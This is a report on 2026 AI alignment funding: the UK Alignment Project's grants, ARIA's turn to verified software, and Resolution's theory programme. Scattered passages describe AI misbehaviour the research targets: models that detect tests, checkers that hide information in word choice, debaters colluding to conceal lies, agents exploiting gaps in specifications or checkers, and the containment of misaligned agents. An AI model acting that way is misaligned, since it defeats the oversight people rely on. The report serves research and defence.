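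The agenda's part on **probabilistic methods** includes the question of which mathematical frameworks can support sound reasoning under logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory gives every statement of arithmetic a probability of 0 or 1, because logic already settles it. Yet someone who cannot compute the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π should consider it about 10% likely to be a 7. The question matters for prover-estimator debate because Bob's estimates are often of this kind.

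**Learning theory** covers what training does to a model. One proposed question is what change in the training data would produce a given change in behaviour. The institute suggests trying singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models, such as neural networks, where many parameter settings give the same behaviour.

The more empirical areas include interpretability, test design and cognitive science. The agenda also covers AI control, which uses practical measures, such as limiting what a system can do and having other models oversee it, to prevent harm from systems that nobody can fully trust.

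Some of the funding terms suited experiments better than theory. The UK AI Security Institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the programme in general. It normally paid monthly in arrears, after researchers had reported on agreed milestones. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute also required each proposal to have clear, tangible outputs. A team building a benchmark can plan its work this way more easily than a mathematician, who can't promise to prove a difficult lemma by a set date.

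### The first round

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The published timetable allowed one week for the first review, which would have meant reading more than 100 applications a day. The institute shortlisted 101 applications, and its researchers helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. In February 2026, the institute announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries, about 7% of applications.

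The UK AI Security Institute also announced another £12 million in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this. Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute, and several philanthropic and venture funds also joined. If the 60 projects shared the whole £27 million, they would receive an average of £450,000 each.

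Grant sizes probably varied a lot. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects received $165,000 each (roughly £90,000 if these are Canadian dollars) for one year, with the possibility of a second. The ELLIS Institute, a research centre in Tübingen, Germany, received enough to employ five researchers full-time for two years (ELLIS Institute, 2026).

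### Theory and experiment among the grants

Announcements from the institute, Stanford, the ELLIS Institute and CIFAR (a Canadian research organisation) describe ten of the funded projects. The table classifies each by the results it promises. Theoretical projects mainly promise a mathematical model or guarantee, and empirical projects mainly promise a trained system or measurements of real models. Mixed projects combine mathematics with experiments on models or data. A question mark indicates a doubtful case.

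| Project leaders | Expected result | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris | An economic theory of rules, incentives and memory for AI systems | Theoretical |
| Zhijing Jin | Game-theoretic guarantees for groups of AI agents | Theoretical |
| Benjamin Van Roy | A mathematical model of how training can produce misalignment | Theoretical |
| John Duchi | An account of the data that agents need to reflect honest human preferences | Theoretical (?) |
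| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | A more predictable training method, with tests at a meaningful scale | Mixed |
| Bei Jiang | Statistical methods for measuring very rare failures | Mixed |
| Linglong Kong | A statistical framework for correcting models after release | Mixed (?) |
| Yonatan Kahn | Simulated physics data for testing theories of learning | Mixed (?) |
| LawZero | An AI system designed to be safe, called Scientist AI | Empirical (?) |
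| ELLIS Institute | Tools for studying whether models notice tests | Empirical |

Four of the projects are theoretical, four are mixed and two are empirical. Duchi's could become mixed if his team tries its ideas on real models. Kong's could be classed as mainly theoretical, since its title includes "statistical foundations", and Kahn's as mainly empirical, since its main product is data. LawZero's could be classed as mixed because its design draws on theory, though the project is mostly about building a system. Depending on how these four are classified, there are three to five theoretical projects and one to three empirical ones.

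These ten projects are too few to show the balance of all 60, and they are not a random sample. The institute chose three of them to illustrate the range of its grants, and the other seven are known from announcements by their own funders or universities. The ten do show that the institute funded a substantial amount of theory, much of it about training or incentives.

Van Roy's project is the most direct attempt to explain misalignment. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, he will develop a general model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. Such a model could help settle disputes that now depend on intuition, such as whether more training reduces or worsens misalignment. Its value will depend on whether its assumptions resemble the way companies train their systems.

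Silverstein and Ganguli are studying how a network reaches its final settings. An ordinary training method behaves roughly like a ball that rolls downhill with friction and stops in a valley that is hard to predict. In their method, Energy Conserving Descent, the ball rolls without friction and does not settle. Under suitable assumptions, researchers can then use physics to calculate the share of time it spends in each region. If the theory gave a 90% chance of a simple but misaligned solution and a 10% chance of a more complex, aligned one, developers would know this before training and could try to change the odds. Silverstein and Ganguli will test whether this predictability gives them practical control, and whether changing the attention blocks of a transformer (the usual design for language models) speeds up the method.

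Jiang's project is about failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. To show that a failure rate is below one in ten million, testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure. Statisticians in other fields have methods that need fewer trials. One is to divide a rare event into stages. If a failure requires three steps, and each has a 1 in 200 chance once the previous one has happened, the total risk is one in eight million. Testers could estimate the chance of each step from a few thousand trials, as long as they could restart the system from the step before. Brooks notes that people who evaluate language models seldom use such methods.

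Kong will study whether further training can correct a model that starts to cheat or drift from its purpose after release. Amii (2026), the Canadian institute where he and Jiang work, describes this as correction in real time. A negative answer would also be useful, because developers would then know they need more fundamental safeguards than retraining.

The non-profit LawZero, which Bengio founded, is building Scientist AI. One part tracks where each piece of web data came from and how far to trust it. If a forum post contains a false claim, the system could learn that somebody made the claim rather than learn the claim as fact. This should also make it less likely to pick up people's bad habits. In another part, one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have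 as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives people or pursues hidden aims. Readable messages alone would not be enough, because the two components could still pass hidden information through their choice of words.

The ELLIS Institute's project, led by Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, studies models that can tell a test from real use. The researchers will build benchmarks for this ability and look for signs of it inside the network. They also plan to publish recipes for building models with a deliberate flaw, for checking whether detection methods work, and software for steering a model's behaviour from the inside. A tester might use this software to suppress a model's internal signal for "this is a test" and see whether its answers get worse. All the results will be open-source, so theorists can use them too. If a model can tell training from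 use, a theorem about its behaviour in training is weak evidence about its behaviour in use.

### Money from AI developers

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the fund and almost half of the money added in February 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also contribute. All four companies could lose money if research showed that their systems were unsafe.

OpenAI describes its grant as support for independent research that can be pursued outside the leading companies. The non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer the grant. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports OpenAI's promise that the money will affect only how many projects the institute can support, not which ones it chooses. The timing makes this fairly credible for the first round, because the institute published its agenda in July 2025 and planned to make its decisions in November,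 three months before OpenAI announced its contribution. Anthropic and Amazon, however, had been partners from the beginning.

The institute's published safeguards deal mainly with bias among its own staff. A "research sponsor" from the institute helps each shortlisted applicant with the proposal but cannot sit on the panel that assesses it. The institute also considers conflicts of interest, starting with the first review of proposals. A selection board makes the final decisions.

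The rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria, so a company could presumably decline to fund a project it disliked, though another partner could still support it. The institute decides on publication restrictions case by case, partly according to who is funding the project. A guaranteed right to publish would better protect researchers, especially those who test a funder's own models.

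Theory is somewhat less exposed to this problem than experiments. A company might influence which models or failures researchers test, but anyone can check a proof, regardless of who paid for it. The agenda also includes an explicit request for impossibility results, which could embarrass a company that relied on the method in question.

Developers could still influence which questions the project funds. Zico Kolter, one of its seven advisers, also sits on OpenAI's board. And the project looks for ways to make powerful AI safe, a goal that companies can support without slowing down. An organisation such as MIRI, which wants an international halt, would spend the money very differently. But the project had this focus before OpenAI joined, and the focus probably owes at least as much to the British government, which wants people to trust AI enough to adopt it.

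### First papers and the second round

Two papers from 2026 acknowledge support from the Alignment Project. The paper by Chen, Kalai and Xi on verifying a single AI system without an opposing debater is purely theoretical, while *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* is empirical. Midtraining comes between a model's general training and its final fine-tuning, and developers can use it to train the model on texts about how an AI system should behave. The midtraining researchers, who also had a grant from Coefficient Giving, used AI to write synthetic training data and to carry out experiments under their supervision.

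When the first grants were announced, the UK AI Security Institute and the UK government both said a second round would open in the summer of 2026. The round did not open, and by August the institute had closed applications and told researchers it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

The institute gave no reason, but a lack of money and the loss of staff are two likely ones. In February it had described the £27 million as available for alignment research, but by August it said it had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. If so, a second round would have needed new money. Irving and much of the institute's alignment team also left for Resolution during 2026.

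The departures could affect existing grants too. The institute had told applicants to expect monthly calls with their research sponsors, so 60 projects would need about 60 calls a month with researchers who understand the work. Some of those projects, including the one at the ELLIS Institute, have two years of funding.

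## ARIA's turn to verified software from November 2025

ARIA changed its programme by choice, unlike the UK AI Security Institute, which lost much of its alignment team. By November 2025 ARIA had cancelled its largest planned grant, for the machine learning behind the gatekeeper. Within months it also dropped the planned second phase of work on power grids and other physical systems. The programme now mainly funds tools that help AI systems write software with machine-checked proofs, and the use of such proofs to defend against cyberattacks.

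### The cancelled machine-learning award

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to one new non-profit to train AI systems to carry out the gatekeeper procedure. It had already set aside funding for up to five teams to prepare full proposals over three and a half months. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably reject every applicant. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple recalls that it hadn't occurred to him that he could stop so late.

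His main reason was the speed of AI progress. Each of the last four or five leading models had done better than he expected, in his own judgement and in tests by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. He concluded that AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities the gatekeeper needed, whether or not ARIA paid for them. The new organisation would have had two years to build something that ordinary commercial models might outperform by the end of that time.

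Later results support his view on writing proofs. But the award was also meant to produce controllers with a proven limit on their risk, and AI companies have much less reason to build those. A better general-purpose model could help someone train a certified grid controller, but ARIA has not replaced the organisation that was going to train one.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's toolkit, which Dalrymple now wanted to use for checking software, hardware and groups of AI agents as well as for controlling physical systems. He hoped that AI companies would also use the tools in training. A model that has to prove its code correct gets feedback from a small checker, which is harder to cheat than a set of tests because the proof must cover every case. Dalrymple calls this a win for both sides, since models trained on the tools would be better at using them. However, a model could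 still exploit a badly written specification, and public money would help companies build more capable models.

### From power grids to cybersecurity

In early 2026, ARIA cancelled the second phase of its applications work, which would have put certified AI into physical systems. The first-phase teams could finish their projects. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

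ARIA originally wanted to demonstrate a safer way of selling AI, in which customers would receive only a certified product instead of a general-purpose chatbot. This plan made most sense if companies might keep their most dangerous models out of general use. ARIA explains its change of direction by saying that it now considers that hypothesis false, because AI has progressed faster than it projected.

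Nora Ammann, the new programme director, gives another reason in her May 2026 thesis: timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She doesn't explain what changed. There is a possible explanation in Dalrymple's own game, where a player has reason to wait only if they believe the others are waiting too. That would have been hard to believe in 2026, when several companies were releasing stronger models every few months.

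Ammann had worked on the programme since before it began, and ARIA says she was effectively running it alongside Dalrymple before she took over. Dalrymple had also made the largest cut, so the change of director probably explains little of the change of plan.

ARIA chose cybersecurity because AI had become good at finding flaws in software. Its call for cybersecurity proposals, published on 20 May 2026, cites 22 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Another Anthropic model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. But *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026), an open letter about the call, points out that defenders also have to distribute each repair to systems that can't easily stop running, and attackers can use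 the delay. If a program were proven to have no flaws of a certain kind, defenders would no longer have to race attackers to find and repair them.

### The toolkit

Ammann expects the toolkit's heaviest users to be AI agents rather than people. Large groups of agents would write models, specifications and proofs, possibly at a scale several orders of magnitude larger than anything so far.

The work still builds on the shared modelling language that ARIA's theory teams began in 2024. Ammann sets almost no limit on the states a system can have. There may be infinitely many, as long as they are σ-compact, meaning that a sequence of compact sets (closed and bounded ones, in ordinary space) covers them all. The possible positions of a drone meet this condition because a sequence of ever larger balls covers all of space.

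The agents would keep their work in a database that accepts a theorem, or a change to a model, only with a valid proof. For example, a power line might have a capacity of 100 megawatts and already supply 70. One agent adds a factory that needs 20 megawatts, and another adds a housing estate that needs 20. Either change is fine alone, but together they overload the line. Ordinary version control could merge them without detecting the overload, whereas the database would identify the broken limit. It would recheck only the parts that the changes affect.

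Speed matters because the agents learn from rejected attempts. If 1,000 agents each submitted one proof step a second, and each check took a tenth of a second, a single checker could check only 1% of the steps. Ammann therefore wants many checks to run at once, close to the AI models that generate the proofs. Each agent would work on its own copy of the database and share its changes later, so that no agent has to wait for the network.

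The original argument for proof checkers was that people could read the few hundred lines of code they had to trust, but a fast, distributed database is far more complicated. Either a small checker has to do the final check, or someone has to verify the larger system. In its call, ARIA invites teams to verify proof checkers themselves, because AI systems trained to get proofs accepted will tend to find any flaw that lets a false one through.

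People would work mainly on the specifications and assumptions, since no checker can verify that those are right. The planned interfaces would translate between formal statements, diagrams and ordinary language, search for hidden assumptions and strange cases, and show who or what had made each decision. Ammann wants a small team to direct a much larger group of agents this way. She is also looking for ways to check a certificate without seeing the confidential system behind it. Rival companies or governments would need this before they could rely on each other's proofs.

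### From an intention to a checked proof

In its call, ARIA suggests six components that teams might verify. One is the control program for a private network built on WireGuard, which encrypts traffic between devices. The program decides which devices may connect to which. A simplified version shows how a team would go from describing what the program should do to proving that it does it, and how the verified program could still fail.

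The company's intention is that only approved devices can reach its servers, and that a stolen laptop loses access after an administrator revokes it.

1. The team decides what the proof will cover. Here it covers the control program. The team assumes that WireGuard's encryption works and that administrators approve the right people.
2. The team writes a threat model, which lists what an attacker can do. This attacker can read and alter the program's messages, try to register a device, or take over one approved device.
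3. The team turns the intention into a specification: whenever the program sends a server a list of devices to admit, every device on the list is approved at that moment.
4. An AI system writes the program and searches for a proof. The proof considers each kind of event, such as a registration or a revocation, and establishes that if the lists were correct before the event, they are correct after it.
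5. A proof checker accepts the proof.

The stolen laptop may still get in. Suppose an administrator revokes its access at noon, while one server has lost its connection to the control program. The program prepares a correct new list, but the server never receives it and keeps admitting the laptop. The proof is valid, but the specification covers only the lists the program sends, and the company cares about which devices the servers admit.

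A better specification is

if a server admits device d at time t, then d was approved at some moment between t − 10 minutes and t

The team has to change the program to meet this specification. The new version gives each approved device a digital pass that expires after ten minutes, and servers admit only devices with an unexpired pass. If a server admits d at time t, the program issued d's pass at most ten minutes earlier, when d was approved, so the specification holds. A laptop revoked at noon is locked out by 12:10, even if the server has lost contact with the control program.

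But the new proof assumes that the server's clock is right. An attacker who sets the clock back by three hours could still get in as late as 3:10 pm. This time the specification is what the company wanted, and the mistake is in the threat model, which didn't include attacks on the clock.

Ammann's auditing tools would have to catch mistakes like these. For example, they might generate the case of the disconnected server and show it to an administrator, who would decide whether it is acceptable. They would help less against an attacker who persuades the IT department to approve a new laptop, because the program would be working as intended.

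A compiler can also introduce flaws when it translates verified source code into machine code. ARIA wants teams to extend their proofs down to machine code and eventually to the chip, since attackers will turn to whatever layer is still unverified. For many chips, the only description of what each instruction does is a prose manual hundreds of pages long, so someone would first have to write a formal specification.

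### How well verified software resists attack, and what it costs

The best-known evidence comes from HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its teams built formally verified control software for vehicles, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. According to Ammann, expert attackers could not break the software. One verified component was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart.

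HACMS is much better evidence than a proof on paper, because the attackers worked on real machines and could look for mistakes in the assumptions as well as in the code. It also partly answers the objection that nobody can model the world well enough to prove anything about it. If an attacker can only send data to a program, the relevant "world" is whatever data might arrive, and engineers can describe that completely. But the attackers' failure doesn't prove that no attack existed, and they worked before AI could search for one. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive around the time of the pivot, so the agency knew this approach's strengths well and may also have been inclined towards it.

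ARIA estimates that 30–40% of losses from cyberattacks come from the kind of attack that proofs address. The rest involve phishing, other deception, or tampering with software before it reaches the user. ARIA values a robust solution at a trillion pounds a year or more, but achieving that would require verified replacements for most of the world's exposed software.

The main obstacle has been the labor required. The developers of seL4 estimate that verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 20 person-years, and Ammann estimates about 27. Even the lower estimate is equivalent to roughly two lines per person per working day. At that rate, a million lines would take more than 2,000 person-years, and probably longer in practice, since proofs have tended to become harder as systems grow.

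AI can now write many such proofs. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, for which models had to write programs and prove them correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in a version of the programming language Rust and 27% in Lean. The benchmark supplied the specifications, so it did not test whether models could write them correctly, the step that went wrong in the WireGuard example.

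In early 2026 the organisation that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression program found on almost every computer. The team proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. This guarantee is useful, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. The theorem also covers only files that the program itself compressed, so the team would need to state and prove a separate theorem about what happens when an attacker supplies a corrupt file.

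### The cybersecurity projects

ARIA made £20 million available in the May 2026 call, about a third of the programme's budget. It planned to give three to six "blue teams" roughly £2.5–3.5 million each to build and verify software, and a separate red team £2–3 million to attack the results.

ARIA now reports that it is funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from software for containing AI agents to protection for the code on millions of Android devices. Eight awards at the planned sizes would use nearly all of the £20 million or exceed it. ARIA is still accepting proposals, so either some awards are smaller than planned or it expects to spend more.

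Dalrymple's first idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send data over their own wires, but much of that data now travels over the internet. A firewall at each end could protect old equipment that is too expensive to replace. The call still emphasized parts that fit into existing systems. Several of its suggestions are replacements for common software, such as the programs that let administrators log in to remote servers (SSH) or that secure connections to websites (TLS).

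Two of the suggested targets relate more directly to AI safety. One is a system in which every answer or action from a model must pass a series of checks before it takes effect. A team would prove that no answer or action can bypass the checks, but not that the checks detect harm, so a filter that misses one dangerous answer in a hundred would still do so after the proof.

The other would give each AI agent a set of digital permissions that it cannot forge, for example to read one folder or use one website. Here ARIA assumes that an attacker may already have taken over the agent. The proof would establish that the agent can do nothing for which it lacks permission. This would guard against a misaligned agent without requiring anyone to understand its goals. But it would not stop an agent from misusing the permissions it has, for example by sending a damaging email when its job includes sending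 email.

Blue teams work in eight-week cycles, spending the first six weeks building and verifying a component. The red team, which has watched from the beginning, then has one week to break it. In the last week, the teams study the red team's report and agree on a new target with ARIA. This arrangement lets a team choose a harder component as soon as AI makes one feasible.

It also addresses the weakness of proofs, because a red team can ignore the specification and attack the clock. But the red team has only one week, and the plan was for it to deal with three to five blue teams at once. If the red team finds nothing, a blue team has learned more about whether its assumptions contain obvious mistakes than about whether they contain subtle ones.

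ARIA expected each blue team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, and all projects are due to end by late November 2027, leaving time for about seven cycles. Computing could therefore use up to £1.4 million, or around half of a grant. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs but may keep ownership of the software. The original machine-learning organisation, by contrast, would have kept most of its inventions secret.

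The call remains open to new blue teams, and ARIA reviews proposals every quarter. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann has left open whether there will be another call for applications that year and who will maintain the toolkit afterwards.

### Whether the original aim survives

ARIA maintains that the programme's core mission has not changed. The theory teams kept their contracts, funding and objectives, and ARIA's *Funded projects* still describes the certificates they are working towards in the original terms, as evidence that a controller combined with a world model meets its specification. Ammann's thesis keeps the idea of limiting the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and the design in which a backup controller takes over from an untrusted one. She still lists energy grids and clinical trials as possible uses. On this view, software is the place to begin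 because results come sooner there and the danger is already present.

That describes the tools fairly, but not their purpose. Ammann no longer aims to persuade the world to keep powerful AI behind gatekeepers. She now aims for what she calls societal resilience, which means making society better able to withstand the effects of AI. A demonstration of AI running a physical system under a proven safety bound is still possible in principle, but ARIA has cancelled both the organisation that would have built the AI and the funding call for applying it to physical systems.

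Most of the new proofs will be about ordinary programs that an AI system wrote, whereas under the gatekeeper plan a certificate would have limited the harm from an AI system in operation. A verified firewall is as useful against a human attacker as against a misaligned model, so it would be worth having even if every model were perfectly aligned. Except for its work on containing AI agents, the programme has therefore moved some distance from the alignment problem.

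ARIA's change of direction may still have been right. A gatekeeper that the leading companies did not adopt would have done little to reduce the danger from their models, however good its mathematics. Verified software helps whoever installs it, even if rival companies never reach an agreement. The argument for the change is strongest if the abandoned goal was out of reach. ARIA has offered more evidence about the pace of AI than about the prospects for an agreement.

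The new plan also depends more on alignment in one respect, because ARIA now expects teams to use the best available AI throughout, including for writing specifications. Dalrymple had wanted to limit the assistants that wrote world models to roughly human ability, so that people could follow their work. A misaligned model could not get a false proof past a sound checker, but it could propose a specification with a gap, such as the one that let in the stolen laptop, and then supply a valid proof that the software meets that specification.

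Ammann recognises this dependence. Her thesis lists as an open question whether ARIA should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030, and she says the programme will keep monitoring how well alignment methods work as models improve. The programme has no project of its own to answer the question, so it will have to rely on research funded by others.

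## Philanthropic money for theory done with AI assistance in 2026

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team joined researchers from Timaeus, which studies the mathematics of learning, to launch a non-profit called Sequent, soon renamed Resolution. Irving told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he had left the institute for family reasons. His team there had tried to bring more researchers into alignment. Resolution will also hire people, but it is betting more heavily on automated alignment research, in which AI systems do much of the proving, coding and experimenting.

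### The grant

In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The base amount is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and the research's computing needs. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it the organisation's biggest technical safety grant yet, according to Pirate Wires (2026). The grant is slightly more than Coefficient gave to all technical safety work in 2025, though Resolution may spend it over several years.

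Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, so the two sides must have been talking before the public launch. The Alignment Project took more than six months to choose its first grants. Coefficient could move faster because it was backing one group whose work it could already judge. But Resolution now depends on a single donor and hopes to raise larger sums from others once it has results.

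Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley. Eighty would be more people than Gavin counted across his theory agendas in 2023. A handful of research directors will choose their own topics, hire their own teams, and report to Irving. The founders admit that they may take experienced researchers from other groups, and they don't plan to train beginners.

The money pays for mathematicians, engineers, AI usage, and processors for small and medium-sized experiments, but not for training large models. A small part will go to other organisations as grants.

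### What Resolution plans to study

AI companies mostly study alignment on the strongest models they have. Irving doubts that the results will carry over to systems more capable than people. He gave 80,000 Hours the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022. Its developers first trained it on factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Sparrow is weak evidence about today's models, which generalise better. But nobody has data on systems beyond human level, so Irving wants to add small experiments that imitate problems expected later, and mathematical models of those problems.

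One goal is an asymptotic guarantee for an oversight procedure such as debate. It would have the form

for every δ > 0 there is an N such that, after N rounds of training, P(unsafe behaviour) ≤ δ

Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with a value for every action in every situation, has a comparable guarantee. The values converge to the correct ones if the algorithm keeps trying every entry and adjusts the values by suitably shrinking steps. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens (word pieces) from a vocabulary of 50,000 could face about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ different situations. It will never encounter most of them, so it has to generalise, and the proof for Q-learning doesn't cover generalisation.

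Resolution therefore doesn't aim to prove such guarantees for neural networks. Its theorists will assume something about what training achieves and prove that the oversight procedure is safe if the assumption holds.

The portfolio also includes heuristic arguments, which the UK institute had put on its own agenda. Another area is personas, or clusters of traits that tend to occur together in a model. In one experiment, a model that researchers trained to write insecure code also began to praise dictators. If theorists understood such clusters, developers might be able to preserve a good one throughout training.

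Resolution groups agent foundations with game theory, including the theory of programs that can read each other's code. If two such programs each cooperate only when they can prove that the other will, Löb's theorem implies that both will find a proof and cooperate. The same theorem stops an agent from fully trusting its successor. The cooperation result matters for debate because two debaters that could reason about each other in this way might agree not to expose each other's lies.

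Resolution hopes to apply such ideas to language models, whereas MIRI studied ideal agents in general. Irving's best guess is that a combination of personas, learning theory and scalable oversight will work, and that agent foundations and philosophy will help researchers think about its parts.

Irving doesn't expect every area to succeed. If six areas each had an independent 15% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 62%. The chances are probably not independent, though, because Irving's central expectation is superintelligence within two or three years, which could be too little time for any of the six.

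### Singular learning theory

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models, such as neural networks, that violate an assumption of textbook statistics. The assumption is that a model has one best setting of its parameters and fits the data worse in every direction away from it. In many neural networks, doubling one weight and halving the next changes nothing, so a curve of settings gives the same behaviour.

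Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Take a trained network and consider all nearby settings whose loss (average error) is within ε of its own. If V(ε) is the volume of that region, then for small ε, ignoring a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant. The coefficient measures how fast the region shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter.

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and its loss is a² + b². The settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so making the tolerance ε 100 times stricter makes the disc 100 times smaller. The exponent of ε, λ, is 1. If the loss is instead a², and b can range from −1 to 1, the settings form a strip of area 4√ε. The same change in tolerance makes the strip only ten times smaller, so λ = ½. Both models have two parameters, but the second is effectively simpler. In a textbook model λ is half the number of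 parameters, while in a neural network it can be far lower.

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a space of millions of dimensions. Researchers instead let the weights wander at random near the trained setting, with a pull towards low loss, and see how much the loss rises:

λ̂ = n × (average loss while wandering − loss at the trained setting) / log n

where n is the number of training examples. The loss rises more around a delicate solution than around one that tolerates many changes.

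Hoogland, Wang, Murfet and colleagues applied this to a language model in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024). They trained a small transformer with about three million parameters for 50,000 steps and estimated λ during training, and the resulting curve had five stages.

| Training steps | Change in estimated λ | What the model was learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
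| 900–6,500 | +22.5 | Common longer phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | −1.6 | The first part of a copying mechanism |
| 8,500–17,000 | +8.6 | The rest of the copying mechanism |
| 17,000–50,000 | +1.8 | Nothing the researchers could identify |

With the copying mechanism, a model that has read "Harry Potter" can predict "Potter" when it next sees "Harry". In the third stage, the model became simpler by this measure while its predictions improved. Most of these changes are hard to see from the loss curve alone, which falls fairly smoothly.

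The coefficient showed when something had changed, but Hoogland and colleagues needed other tests to find out what the model had learned. Interpretability researchers had already discovered the copying mechanism without this theory. The model was also tiny, though Resolution says that Timaeus has since connected the theory to practical applications in models with billions of parameters.

### How learning theory could support debate

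The debate theorems don't establish that training produces debaters who play well, a gap that Buhl and colleagues acknowledge in their safety case. Singular learning theory suggests what part of the missing argument could look like. For a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all parameter settings, each solution has a score of roughly

F = nL + λ log n

where L is the solution's average loss on n examples. The learner favours the solution with the lowest F.

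Suppose a debater could learn a shallow strategy of making confident claims that sound well sourced, with complexity λ = 50, or could learn to check each claim carefully, with λ = 150. Careful checking scores 0.01 points more per debate. After 10,000 debates it has gained 100 points, but the penalty for its extra complexity is 100 × log 10,000, or about 921, so the learner favours the shallow strategy. Careful checking becomes the favoured strategy after about 117,000 debates. Developers could use a theorem on these lines to work out how much training they need before the debate guarantee applies.

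No such theorem exists for real debate training. The formula assumes a fixed source of data, but each debater's opponent is also learning. Companies train networks through small adjustments, which may never reach the solution that a Bayesian learner would favour. Nobody knows how to calculate λ for a strategy that the model hasn't found yet. A model that deliberately avoided a strategy would break any assumption that training explores fairly. Even so, this turns the vague worry about reachable strategies into questions that researchers can test on small models.

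Debate could in turn supply what learning theory lacks. Resolution compares training to a machine with knobs. Learning theory might show which knobs matter and when to turn them, but someone still has to judge which behaviour is good. Scalable oversight methods such as debate are meant to help with that.

Experiments on current models can't settle the matter alone. Irving told 80,000 Hours that models manage only a couple of turns of debate before their accuracy decays, while the theory is about long debates. He wrote in a forum comment that most experiments since obfuscated arguments were discovered have been too weak to detect them.

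### Why AI assistance might favour theory

If AI systems produce research faster than people can read it, someone has to separate real progress from work that only looks good. Resolution argues that theory helps because researchers can try to prove that an idea works in a simplified setting, as well as testing it by experiment.

Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 ideas, of which ten are good. An experiment that passes 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones leaves nine good ideas and 99 bad ones, so only 8% of the remaining ideas are good. If an attempted proof has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the experiment's, about eight good ideas and ten bad ones remain. The share of good ideas is then 45%, and a small team could sort through all 18 by hand.

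Proofs are also convenient for training AI systems. Irving points out that these systems improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the result, as Lean can check a proof. He thinks that AI companies neglect theory because experiments have worked so well for them for so long.

When Resolution launched, its main evidence that AI could do this work was the May 2026 disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. New evidence from complexity theory, the field on which debate is based, made the case much stronger that autumn.

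In October OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean version. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding answers even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as solving any problem in NP. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

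In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, along with Lean versions, as Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The result concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 30 × 30 table, each has 30! terms when written out in full, or about 10³². A shortcut gives the determinant in roughly 9,000 multiplications. The AI systems proved that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

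### Proving a theorem and choosing a definition

Leslie Valiant defined VP and VNP in the late 1970s, and Subhash Khot formulated the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, so both problems had precise statements long before AI solved them. The proofs are very strong evidence that AI can settle a stated question, but much weaker evidence that it can decide which question to ask. Moshkovitz's remark suggests that AI can also invent the objects a proof needs.

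Much of the work in alignment is formulating the question. Suppose an AI system defines an honest model as one whose answers always agree with its own reports of what it believes, then proves that a certain training method produces honest models. Lean could accept the proof, even though a model that lied consistently in both its answers and its reports would count as honest. By contrast, the first version of prover-estimator debate defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false. A proof checker would have caught that error, because a false theorem has no valid proof.

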